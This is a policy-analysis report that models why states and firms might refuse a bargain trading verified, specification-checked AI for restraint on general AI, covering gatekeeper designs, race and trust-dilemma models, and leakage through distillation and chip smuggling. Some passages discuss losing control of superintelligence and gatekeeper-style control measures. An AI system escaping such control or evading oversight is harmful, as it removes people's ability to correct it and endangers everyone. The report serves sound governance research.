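# States and firms that refuse a bargain trading verified AI for restraint

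## The bargain and the actors who might refuse it

Some researchers who expect very capable artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous have proposed a trade, called *the bargain* in this report. States and firms would stop building and running general AI systems above an agreed limit (*restraint*) and would accept checks that they had done so. In return, they would get access to *verified AI*, a different kind of powerful AI that comes with a proof, or at least a checkable argument, that its behaviour stays within a stated specification.

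The bargain is a proposal that no government or company has agreed to, and nobody has built verified AI as broad as it would require. Still, it is specific enough to ask what would happen if someone refused it. Unlike a country that stays out of a trade pact, which mostly hurts itself, a country or firm that keeps building unrestricted AI may make everyone else's restraint pointless.

### The acute risk period

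The worry behind the bargain is that a single project will at some point be able to build an AI system that causes an unrecoverable catastrophe, because its makers either misuse it or lose control of it. The *acute risk period* begins then and continues until something reliably stops anyone from building such a system. It ends with *stabilization*, a state of the world in which no one can build a catastrophic AI system, and which lasts until people can do such work safely. One careful team learning to build a safe system does not end the period, since the next team may be careless.

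One approach is to win the race to build a general agent, hope that it does what its makers intend, and use it to keep competitors from catching up. The outcome then depends on a system whose inner workings its makers do not understand. The alternative is to use AI that is limited to a stated job for a stated time, and whose plans people can check before they switch it on.

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as "davidad", proposed a detailed design of this second kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The design would separate three jobs that a general agent would do all at once: learning how the world works and what people want from it, planning, and acting. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model*, which argues against merging planning, decisions, performance and auditing into one opaque process.

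The first component is a world model, a formal description of the parts of the world that the AI could affect. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which draws on conversations with Dalrymple, describes language models close to human level drafting it from the scientific literature while people check it line by line. Any single model will be wrong somewhere, so the design uses a set of models, and a plan fails if it looks harmful in any one of them. If *M* is the set, *S* is the specification and ε is the chance of failure that people will tolerate, a plan passes when P<sub>m</sub>(*S* holds) ≥ 1 − ε for every model *m* in *M*.

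The second component is the specification, which is where politics enters. Stakeholders state what must not happen, for instance that the system must not raise anyone's chance of dying. Most of these demands are prohibitions, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe rather than settle what a good world looks like. Dalrymple, as cited by Kolly and Segerie, compares this to protecting a person's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. Where stakeholders disagree, a program that Dalrymple calls a bargaining solver calculates what each candidate plan is worth to each of them and picks one where no stakeholder could do better without another doing worse. The stakeholders then review the choice before deployment, by something like a weighted majority vote.

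The verifier comes last and checks the plan against the specification in the world model. Capable but untrusted AI can help search for the proof, because its suggestions affect only how long the check takes, not whether the answer is right.

The design includes a coalition from the start, but its membership is undecided. Kolly and Segerie ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would carry. An actor that dislikes the weight it is offered has a reason to stay out, regardless of the technology.

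In 2024 Dalrymple marked the original post as largely outdated. That same year, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presented the general form of the idea, defining a family of approaches by the same three components. It defines a system as guaranteed safe if a verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets its specification relative to the world model. That guarantee may be a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The world model has to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. The AI can be produced by any method and may remain uninterpretable.

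"Guaranteed" here means guaranteed relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>. If δ is one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps. One remedy they discuss is to deploy a system for a limited time only, and to shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

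### Why the plan needs others to hold back

A proof about one AI system has no bearing on what another laboratory trains. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that solving the technical problem is not enough unless the solutions are implemented everywhere.

Kolly and Segerie argue that verification on this scale is slow and expensive and needs help from AI close to human-level generality, so it can only happen at about the time when a reckless project could also succeed. They estimate that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and the plan might fail quickly if the laboratories could not all agree. In the roadmap Dalrymple gave them, the laboratories make formal commitments by 2028 and an international consortium is in place by 2029.

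Dalrymple later put rough figures on the terms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, hired him to run a research programme. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets an autonomous agent act only within guardrails the parties have agreed on. Dalrymple argued that the players could rationally agree to use frontier AI only inside gatekeepers if they believed this would make the world safe against rogue AI in less than 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI. These figures rest on a simplified two-player model, so they give only a rough sense of scale. At the limits of these conditions, members would accept about a twentieth of the potential value of unconstrained AI for nearly 15 years.

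### The terms of the exchange

The first benefit for members in return for restraint would be the use of verified systems and what they produce. Dalrymple suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating mobile-network capacity as early uses. Dalrymple and colleagues add larger ones, such as rewriting the world's buggy software so that it provably lacks those bugs, or screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a pathogen. They also expect most of the cost to come early, after which checking a new system against existing specifications is cheap. If so, a coalition could supply latecomers at little extra cost.

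Members would also get a say in the specifications and face a lower risk of catastrophe. Non-members would share in that lower risk, because a coalition that prevents a global catastrophe prevents it for every country. The coalition could still deny them other benefits, such as access to its drug-design system. The *exclusive benefit* of joining is whatever the coalition can in principle withhold from non-members. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a related arrangement in which a coalition of democracies shares the benefits of its AI with states that support the coalition.

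In return, a member stops training and running general AI above the limit. It gives up the income from such systems and any chance of a decisive lead over its rivals, and it has to let outsiders inspect its data centres. The limit is open to negotiation. A 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence, for example, would cap the computing power used for training.

Verified AI is easier to check than restraint, at least in principle. Any party can run a proof certificate through a proof checker without trusting whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which states could ratify in large part because each could verify that the others were not using civilian activities for military ends. In practice, the recipient also needs good reason to think that the proof concerns the system in front of them, as Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's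 revised thesis of May 2026.

Checking restraint is harder than checking an AI system, because it requires showing that other systems do not exist. A certificate for a grid controller cannot show that its owner has no secret training run. The closest example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a verified program that manages a data centre, allocates computing power within legal caps, and keeps unauthorised applications off cryptographically secured hardware. This could work well in a data centre whose owner has agreed to install it, but a state that refuses the bargain has not agreed to do so.

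### How far along verified AI is

Safeguarded AI was the most direct attempt to produce the goods that a coalition would have to offer, and it has changed course. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the strand meant to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon be developed without his funding. ARIA moved the strand's £18m into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA (2026) reported that in spring 2026 he handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it with him from the start.

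In her revised thesis, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely", and that the programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page described a £59m programme, due to end in late 2027, that was putting £22m into eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. ARIA said it had also turned to cybersecurity because fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for harm as well as for good, might stay out of open circulation. If that hypothesis is false, a bargain that depends on few actors having dangerous AI is harder to strike.

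Engineers can already verify some software to a very high standard. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating system core that withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Running a pharmaceutical industry with a verified AI would require far more. AI has become very good at finding proofs, so the hard part is shifting to the specifications and assumptions. People still have to audit these, and for an open-ended task they may be impossible to write down well.

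In 2023 Kolly and Segerie called the full plan "impossible right now", though they hoped later AI would help build it. A sceptical reader replied that they doubted anyone could prove even a robot factory safe by this method, and that a factory was about the least such AI must handle to be useful. If that reader is right, the coalition would have little to offer in return for restraint.

### Holdouts, defectors and free-riders

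Suppose nonetheless that the goods exist and a coalition offers them. A *holdout* is a state or firm that never accepts restraint while others do. A *defector* accepts it and then breaks it, openly or in secret. Both can carry out the same forbidden training run, but they call for different responses. The coalition has the right to inspect a defector and has to catch it, whereas a holdout has broken no promise and has to be persuaded, bought off or coerced.

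*Free-rider* describes what an actor gains. A free-rider enjoys the safety that others' restraint produces without restraining itself. Most holdouts are free-riders, and so is a secret defector until it is discovered.

The most serious holdout is a leading AI power, today the United States or China. It could develop verified AI on its own, so the offer is worth less to it than to others, and it would give up the most by accepting restraint. It may also be a *pivotal holdout*, an actor whose refusal alone would prevent stabilization. Dalrymple's case for joining, as Kolly and Segerie report it, assumes that decision-makers believe even the winner of a race faces a real chance of catastrophe. A leading power whose government does not believe this has little reason to join.

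A middle power with chips has large data centres and the money to fill them, but no frontier laboratory. It stands to gain much more from access to other people's AI than a state that has one. This makes it easier to win over but also gives it a motive to hold out for better terms. Its refusal matters because it could train AI with published methods or let others train on its machines.

A small state with no AI industry to restrain might also refuse the bargain and offer a haven to AI developers. It would sell them permission to operate without the restraints, much as some states sell ship registrations or low taxes, and that permission would be worth more as more countries accepted restraint. The danger comes from the developers who move there, and they would still have to bring in chips and electricity.

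Unlike a state, a firm cannot sign a treaty, and is bound by one only through the law of the state where it operates. It can refuse the bargain before such a law exists, lobby against the law, or move elsewhere. In Dalrymple's roadmap, the laboratories were to commit themselves before any international consortium was formed, so the first refusals would have come from companies. The bargain also suits companies badly, because one whose business is general AI may see a consortium's verified systems mainly as competition.

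These actors can also work together. A firm under restraint at home could register in a haven and rent chips in a middle power, and the three might run a project that none could manage alone.

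## When refusing pays

A government or firm that is thinking of refusing the bargain has to compare its prospects inside the coalition with its prospects outside. The comparison fits into one inequality. This is an illustrative model, and its numbers are invented ones that show how the parts interact, not estimates. An actor joins if

(1 − λ)*E* + *P* + *rD* ≥ *C* + *qV*

The left side is the total the actor would lose by refusing. *E* is the exclusive benefit of membership, and λ (*leakage*) is the share of it that reaches non-members anyway, for instance through copying or resale, so the actor loses only (1 − λ)*E* by refusing. λ depends on how well a coalition can keep its goods to itself. *P* is the penalty the actor expects for staying out, which counts only as far as the threat is credible. In the last term, *r* is the probability of catastrophe that the actor's own refusal adds, and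 *D* is what the actor would lose in a catastrophe.

The right side adds up what the actor would give up by joining. *C* is the burden of restraint, such as lost income and inspections. *q* is the chance that refusing would give the actor a decisive lead over its rivals, and *V* is how much it values that lead.

The model leaves out the safety that other parties' restraint produces, because the actor benefits from it whether or not it joins. This omission is how the model accounts for free-riding. A government can be terrified of AI and still refuse if it thinks its refusal makes little difference.

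### A worked case

Suppose a state puts *E* at 10 and λ at 0.4, expects a penalty of 3, and thinks its refusal would add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100. The left side is then 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. The state would lose 4 through restraint and sees a 10% chance of a lead worth 50, so the right side is 4 + 5 = 9. Because the left side is larger, the state joins.

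If leakage rises to 0.7, the exclusive benefit shrinks to 3, the left side falls to 8, and the state refuses. The state switches from accepting to refusing at a leakage of 0.6.

If leakage is again 0.4 but the government believes its refusal adds no risk, *r* is zero, both sides equal 9, and the state is indifferent. Any further temptation would then keep it out. If the government instead thought its refusal added more than six points of risk, it would join even if the whole exclusive benefit leaked.

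LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, reached a similar result with a different kind of model. In it, AI researchers work in groups, decide whether to give something up to follow an ethical norm, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. If too few people in a group follow the norm, everyone in it may lose part of what they have. However many follow it, those who ignore the norm end up ahead of those who follow it by exactly what the followers give up. A researcher therefore gains by following the norm only if doing so might give the group enough followers, and only if failure looks dangerous. In the simulations, cooperation did best in small groups where it required little sacrifice and people saw a high risk in failing.

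### Which term decides for which holdout

For a leading AI power, the decision depends mainly on *rD* and *qV*. Suppose it could build most of the verified AI itself, so *E* is only 4, and it thinks it has a 40% chance of a decisive lead. With the other numbers as in the worked case, the right side is 24 and the left side is 5.4 plus 100*r*. It joins only if it believes its refusal would add at least about 19 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A pivotal holdout might reasonably believe this, but its government would have to be convinced, and a penalty of 3 hardly affects the decision.

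A middle power with chips has little chance of a decisive lead. If *q* is 0.02 and *r* is half a percentage point, the left side is 9.5 and the right side is 5, so the state joins, and it would keep joining until leakage passes 85%. Its choice depends on the exclusive benefit, so this kind of state is the most sensitive to a rival supplier.

A small state that offers itself as a haven can't hope to gain a lead in AI, so its *C* is the money that developers would bring. It may also believe that developers it turned away would go elsewhere, which puts *r* near zero. The penalty alone would then have to outweigh that money.

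For a firm whose business is general AI, *C* may be most of the firm's value. Its *D* is also smaller than it looks, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however much everyone else loses. Even a firm that believes in the risk therefore has only a weak financial reason to act on it. Its executives would suffer in the catastrophe too, though, and some may care about that more than the share price.

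### Racing and safety

So far *q* and *r* have been fixed numbers, but both depend on what other actors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of how competition changes them. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

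A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level is μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1, so more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

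At an enmity of 1 and with μ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities usually raises the risk because teams can use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it, and a leader that knows the runner-up is close cuts them to stay ahead. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than having each team know only its own.

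In this model a bargain helps by merging competitors and reducing enmity, while each new holdout usually does harm by adding a competitor. Inspections let members check each other's restraint, but they also show how close the members are to one another, which could make a race more reckless if the bargain collapsed.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a less gloomy result. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they find they are close. On balance, public information was less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A race for very capable AI may be highly decisive.

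### Leaders and laggards

The leader may not be the actor with the most reason to refuse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The last choice gives it the best chance of winning and the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states.

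A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the dangerous laggard is highly hostile and fairly capable. It cuts corners on safety because doing so gives it a real chance of winning, and it dreads losing. If it catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can then get the same performance more safely. In the bargain, *V* therefore has to include what an actor escapes by winning as well as what it gains. A frightened runner-up with a modest *q* may have as much reason to refuse as a confident leader.

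*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, came closest to modelling the bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons. In the model, a laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. Either side can resume racing if the other cheats.

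Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the bargain depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one numerical example with high stakes, a laggard one discovery behind refuses because it might still overtake the leader. At a gap of two, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. When near-term discoveries are worth less, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything.

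The draft also gives a reason to reward restraint with technology rather than money. If the leader offers money, it has no reason to go on paying once it is far ahead, and the laggard, foreseeing this, rejects the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. But a benefit that keeps a member able to resume racing also maintains its *q*, and with it the temptation to leave the bargain.

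### The first party to break away

An actor that has joined the bargain can reconsider at any time. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) asked when an actor would gain from secretly breaking an AI agreement. They considered chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been used for or block forbidden work.

Their model has two powers. Mutual compliance is worth 1 to each, while losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay as long as

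*U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1

where *U* is the value of winning a race, *p* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first defector wins if it does not. With *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, the limit for *w* is 0.74, so a defector would need to give itself odds of nearly three to one. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 0.56, which is little better than a coin toss.

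The design of the agreement affects *w*. If the chips only report what they do, the other side can detect a violation quickly and respond with its own unrestricted chips. The defector's chance of winning then stays close to 0.5. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, cheating is harder, but a party that finds a way around them competes against rivals whose chips are still restricted. Agreements based on reporting alone therefore offer the first defector less. But if such an agreement breaks down, every party can immediately use its full computing power in the race.

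Aarne and Petrie apply the same test to joining, except that one party now starts ahead. They argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. With *U* at 1.5, that state would join only if it put the probability of catastrophe above about 17%. At the 10% they use in their main example, it would refuse unless the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth more to the leading state.

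The model probably makes cooperation look too easy. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it would to a government that prefers defeat to extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, and also point out that a state with a big enough lead could give up part of it for safety, so a high risk of catastrophe would not always deter it.

### Is racing self-defeating?

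Some researchers argue that a decisive lead is not worth having, because whoever wins it may lose control of the AI that provides it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racing advocates' own assumption that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A system that could overwhelm every rival's military could also overwhelm its makers if they lost control of it.

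They add that the advantage depends on very fast progress, because other states would keep up if progress were slow. Fast progress also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a race shortens that time further. Before anyone finished such a system, a rival that saw its nuclear deterrent about to fail would have a reason to attack the data centres. If the makers kept control of the system, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a related case that a racing state risks being overtaken, going to war, or losing control of its AI.

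If this is right, *V* is much smaller than it looks and *rD* is much larger. The choice is also no longer a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, traces that structure to the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". Katzke and Futerman instead describe a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by racing only if it expects its rival to race.

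The weak point is what each state expects of its rival. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds. If both count as catastrophes, refusing the bargain *lowers* the risk from 20% to 10%, so *r* is −0.1, which would bring the left side in the worked case down from 11 to −1. Katzke and Futerman answer that states can escape this trap if they can verify each other's restraint.

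Tan makes a harsher version of the point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Two players can each deploy a dangerous AI first or follow the other, and a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. The expected damage therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following. It matters only when the player compares deploying with nobody deploying, which neither player can bring about alone.

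*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates Tan's formulas. To apply them, suppose deployment costs 1 and is safe 80% of the time, a disaster costs 10, and the follower gets a fifth of the value of a safe AI. A player prefers leading to following once that value is above about 2.1, but leading has a positive expected payoff only above about 4.7. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where both players race although they expect to lose by it. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. The bargain is meant to change them through *E* and *P*.

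Other refusers may understand the danger and still prefer the gamble. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad a catastrophe has to be before a self-interested state pauses. Their two states either race, with a 15% risk that the winner's system escapes control, or pause to make development as safe as possible. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds:

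- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races.

Between these values, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and a smaller prize for winning each lower both thresholds. When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. If the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, this happens when losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

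These results overstate the bargain's prospects. A state that pauses in this model develops superintelligence more slowly but may still win, and so can a fully careful team in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Under the bargain, however, a state or firm that accepts restraint gives up the prize for as long as the bargain lasts.

In all these models, the danger that counts is the danger decision-makers perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onwards. But these are weak evidence of what a government would give up. Rendall and colleagues report that US President Donald Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this puts *V* very high and is unlikely to be persuaded by the argument that racing is self-defeating.

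### If verified AI is weaker

The exclusive benefit also depends on how good verified AI is. If it performs worse than unverified AI, *E* falls because members get less from the bargain, and *V* rises because a holdout with unverified AI would have a larger advantage over them. *q* may also rise if members rely on verified AI to compete and defend themselves.

In the worked case, if nothing else changed, *E* could fall from 10 to about 6.7, or *V* could rise from 50 to 70, before the state refused. If both move together, much smaller changes are enough. With *E* at 8 and *V* at 58, each side comes to 9.8 and the state is indifferent. A government that sees no risk in its own refusal is indifferent at the starting values, so any performance gap makes it refuse.

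The race models contain the same gap in other forms. In Roussel and colleagues' model, safety reduces capability because tests and staged deployment slow a project down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, μ measures how much capability matters compared with the advantage from skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, skipping precautions decides the race and no team takes any. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks gives a team little advantage. For the bargain, that would mean making verified AI competitive, which helps both sides of the inequality.

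These models assume a gap without measuring it. The gap probably varies widely by task. Controlling an electricity grid is a job with fairly clear limits, so a verified system might perform almost as well as an unverified one. Military planning and open-ended scientific research are much harder to specify, so the verified option might be far behind or missing altogether. A state hoping for a decisive lead would care most about these uses. Dalrymple's 5% threshold allows for an enormous gap, but only for players who already believe the alternative is likely to be ruinous.

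Making unverified AI safer does not necessarily help either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes risk compensation, in which states that are holding back from the riskiest technologies can be tempted to deploy them once they become safer, offsetting some or all of the gain in safety. A holdout could reason the same way. Each improvement in ordinary AI safety lowers its estimate of *r*, so it may refuse the bargain even though unverified AI is still dangerous.

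## Whether the benefits can be kept from holdouts

Leakage is a single number in the inequality, but a coalition would offer many different goods. A holdout could get some of them freely, others after a delay, and a few hardly at all.

A coalition cannot lower the risk of global catastrophe for its members without lowering it for holdouts too. Economic growth is nearly as hard to withhold. If verified AI makes members' factories more productive, their exports become cheaper or better, and every country that buys them gains. A coalition could prevent this only by refusing to trade, which would also hurt its own members. Most of the extra wages and profits would stay with members, though, so a holdout would get only part of the growth.

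### Products and the systems that make them

A coalition can keep its drug-design AI secret and still fail to keep a drug the AI designs from holdouts. The expensive part of developing a drug is finding a molecule that works and showing that it is safe. Once the drug is on sale, a competent laboratory can work out what is in a tablet, and a holdout that ignores the patent can start making it.

How long copying takes depends on how hard the product is to manufacture. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a US Senate subcommittee that a country can stockpile or smuggle finished computer chips but would struggle to reproduce the full set of machines that make them (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

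Verified software is even easier to copy than a drug, because a copy costs nothing and can include the proof. A holdout can use the proof to check a pirated copy for the flaws and back doors that are a risk with ordinary pirated software. Verification therefore removes one of the usual reasons to buy from the original supplier.

A coalition may not want to keep secure software to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Anyone who updates Firefox gets those fixes, including people in countries where Anthropic refuses to sell.

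The AI itself can be easier to withhold, depending on how the coalition supplies it. If the coalition hands over the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, anyone with the file can run the model on their own machines and pass it on, so one careless or disloyal member can end the coalition's control of that model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and customers send it requests over the internet, so the provider can cut them off at any time. Chips fall in between, because a seller can refuse new orders but cannot take back chips it has already delivered.

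### What a coalition could share, and why

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, surveyed the options for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They distinguish three things that rich countries and AI companies could share:

- resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, training for engineers and information about methods
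- access to finished systems, through applications, hosted models or downloadable weights
- money, such as a share of company profits or tax revenue

Some people who favour sharing AI's benefits want faster growth in poor countries, while others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Governments with leading AI industries may want allies, or may want other states to follow safety rules. To encourage states to follow such rules, Dennis and colleagues suggest an agreement like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Access to AI would depend on taking part in efforts to reduce its risks.

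The bargain needs benefits that the coalition can take back. That rules out much of what would make a poor country independent. A state that has trained its own engineers and owns its own chips keeps both if it leaves, and could use them to build the AI it had promised not to build. Rented computing power is safer in this respect because the provider can adjust or withdraw it.

Money is the easiest benefit to cut off, and a holdout can't copy it. But recipients have reason to doubt it would keep coming. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

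They also warn that sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through ordinary markets. That would be good news for a development agency, but for a coalition it would mean a λ close to 1, because states could get the benefits without joining.

### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access can also leak a model's capabilities. A developer can send the model a very large number of requests and train another model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can distill them too.

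In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

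According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

These figures show that excluded firms can get access, but not how much they gained from it. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on copying. But it competes with them and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has a reason to emphasize copying over their own engineering. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, yet by its own estimate it was three to six months behind the best models. Either a little copying helps a lot, or DeepSeek relied mostly on other things, possibly including OpenAI's models.

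Distillation, or training a new model on a verified system's answers, would copy some of the system's ability but not its guarantee, because the proof applies only to the original. The lack of a guarantee would deter a hospital or a grid operator, but it would hardly deter a holdout that wants power more than assurance. But a copier would probably learn less from a verified system built for one job than from a general assistant. For example, a grid controller that only issues switching instructions reveals little about chemistry.

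### Chips that cross the border anyway

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so chips are the longest-running test of whether a government can withhold an AI benefit. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) lists several ways around the controls. In the largest case it mentions, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

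Holdouts can sometimes get the benefits without smuggling. The paper cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in data centres in South-East Asia. This does not breach American export law, which covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chhabra described a similar gap for models, in which Chinese companies set up subsidiaries in other countries and used American AI from there, until Anthropic barred all majority Chinese-owned firms in September 2025.

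None of this gives a leakage rate for chips, since one prosecution doesn't show how many shipments went undetected. The controls do seem to hurt Chinese laboratories. *2028* reports that executives at the leading ones name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint on their progress.

### How long a lead lasts

A holdout ultimately cares about how long it must wait for AI as good as what members have. The best available measure of that wait is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

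The lag is longer for some abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The British government's AI institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag.

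The lag gives a rough value for λ. Suppose a new capability is useful for *T* months before something better replaces it, its value is spread evenly over that time, and holdouts get an equivalent after *L* months. They miss *L*/*T* of the value, so λ = 1 − *L*/*T*, or zero if *L* is greater than *T*.

| Lag | Useful for 6 months | Useful for 12 months | Useful for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
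| 6 months | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The state in the worked case refuses the bargain once leakage passes 0.6. If capabilities stay useful for a year, it would refuse when the lag is shorter than 4.8 months, and current estimates of the lag fall on both sides of that point. It would refuse at a lag of three months and join at six. If capabilities stay useful for two years, it would refuse even at a lag of six months.

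The formula is crude. Value is often concentrated at the start, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders want to find flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In that case, λ is lower than the table suggests. The formula also ignores the cost of running an open model, which requires chips. And the lags come from a world in which everyone is still building general AI. They show how fast followers catch up by all means, including their own research, which a coalition could not stop by guarding its secrets.

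### Withheld access in 2026

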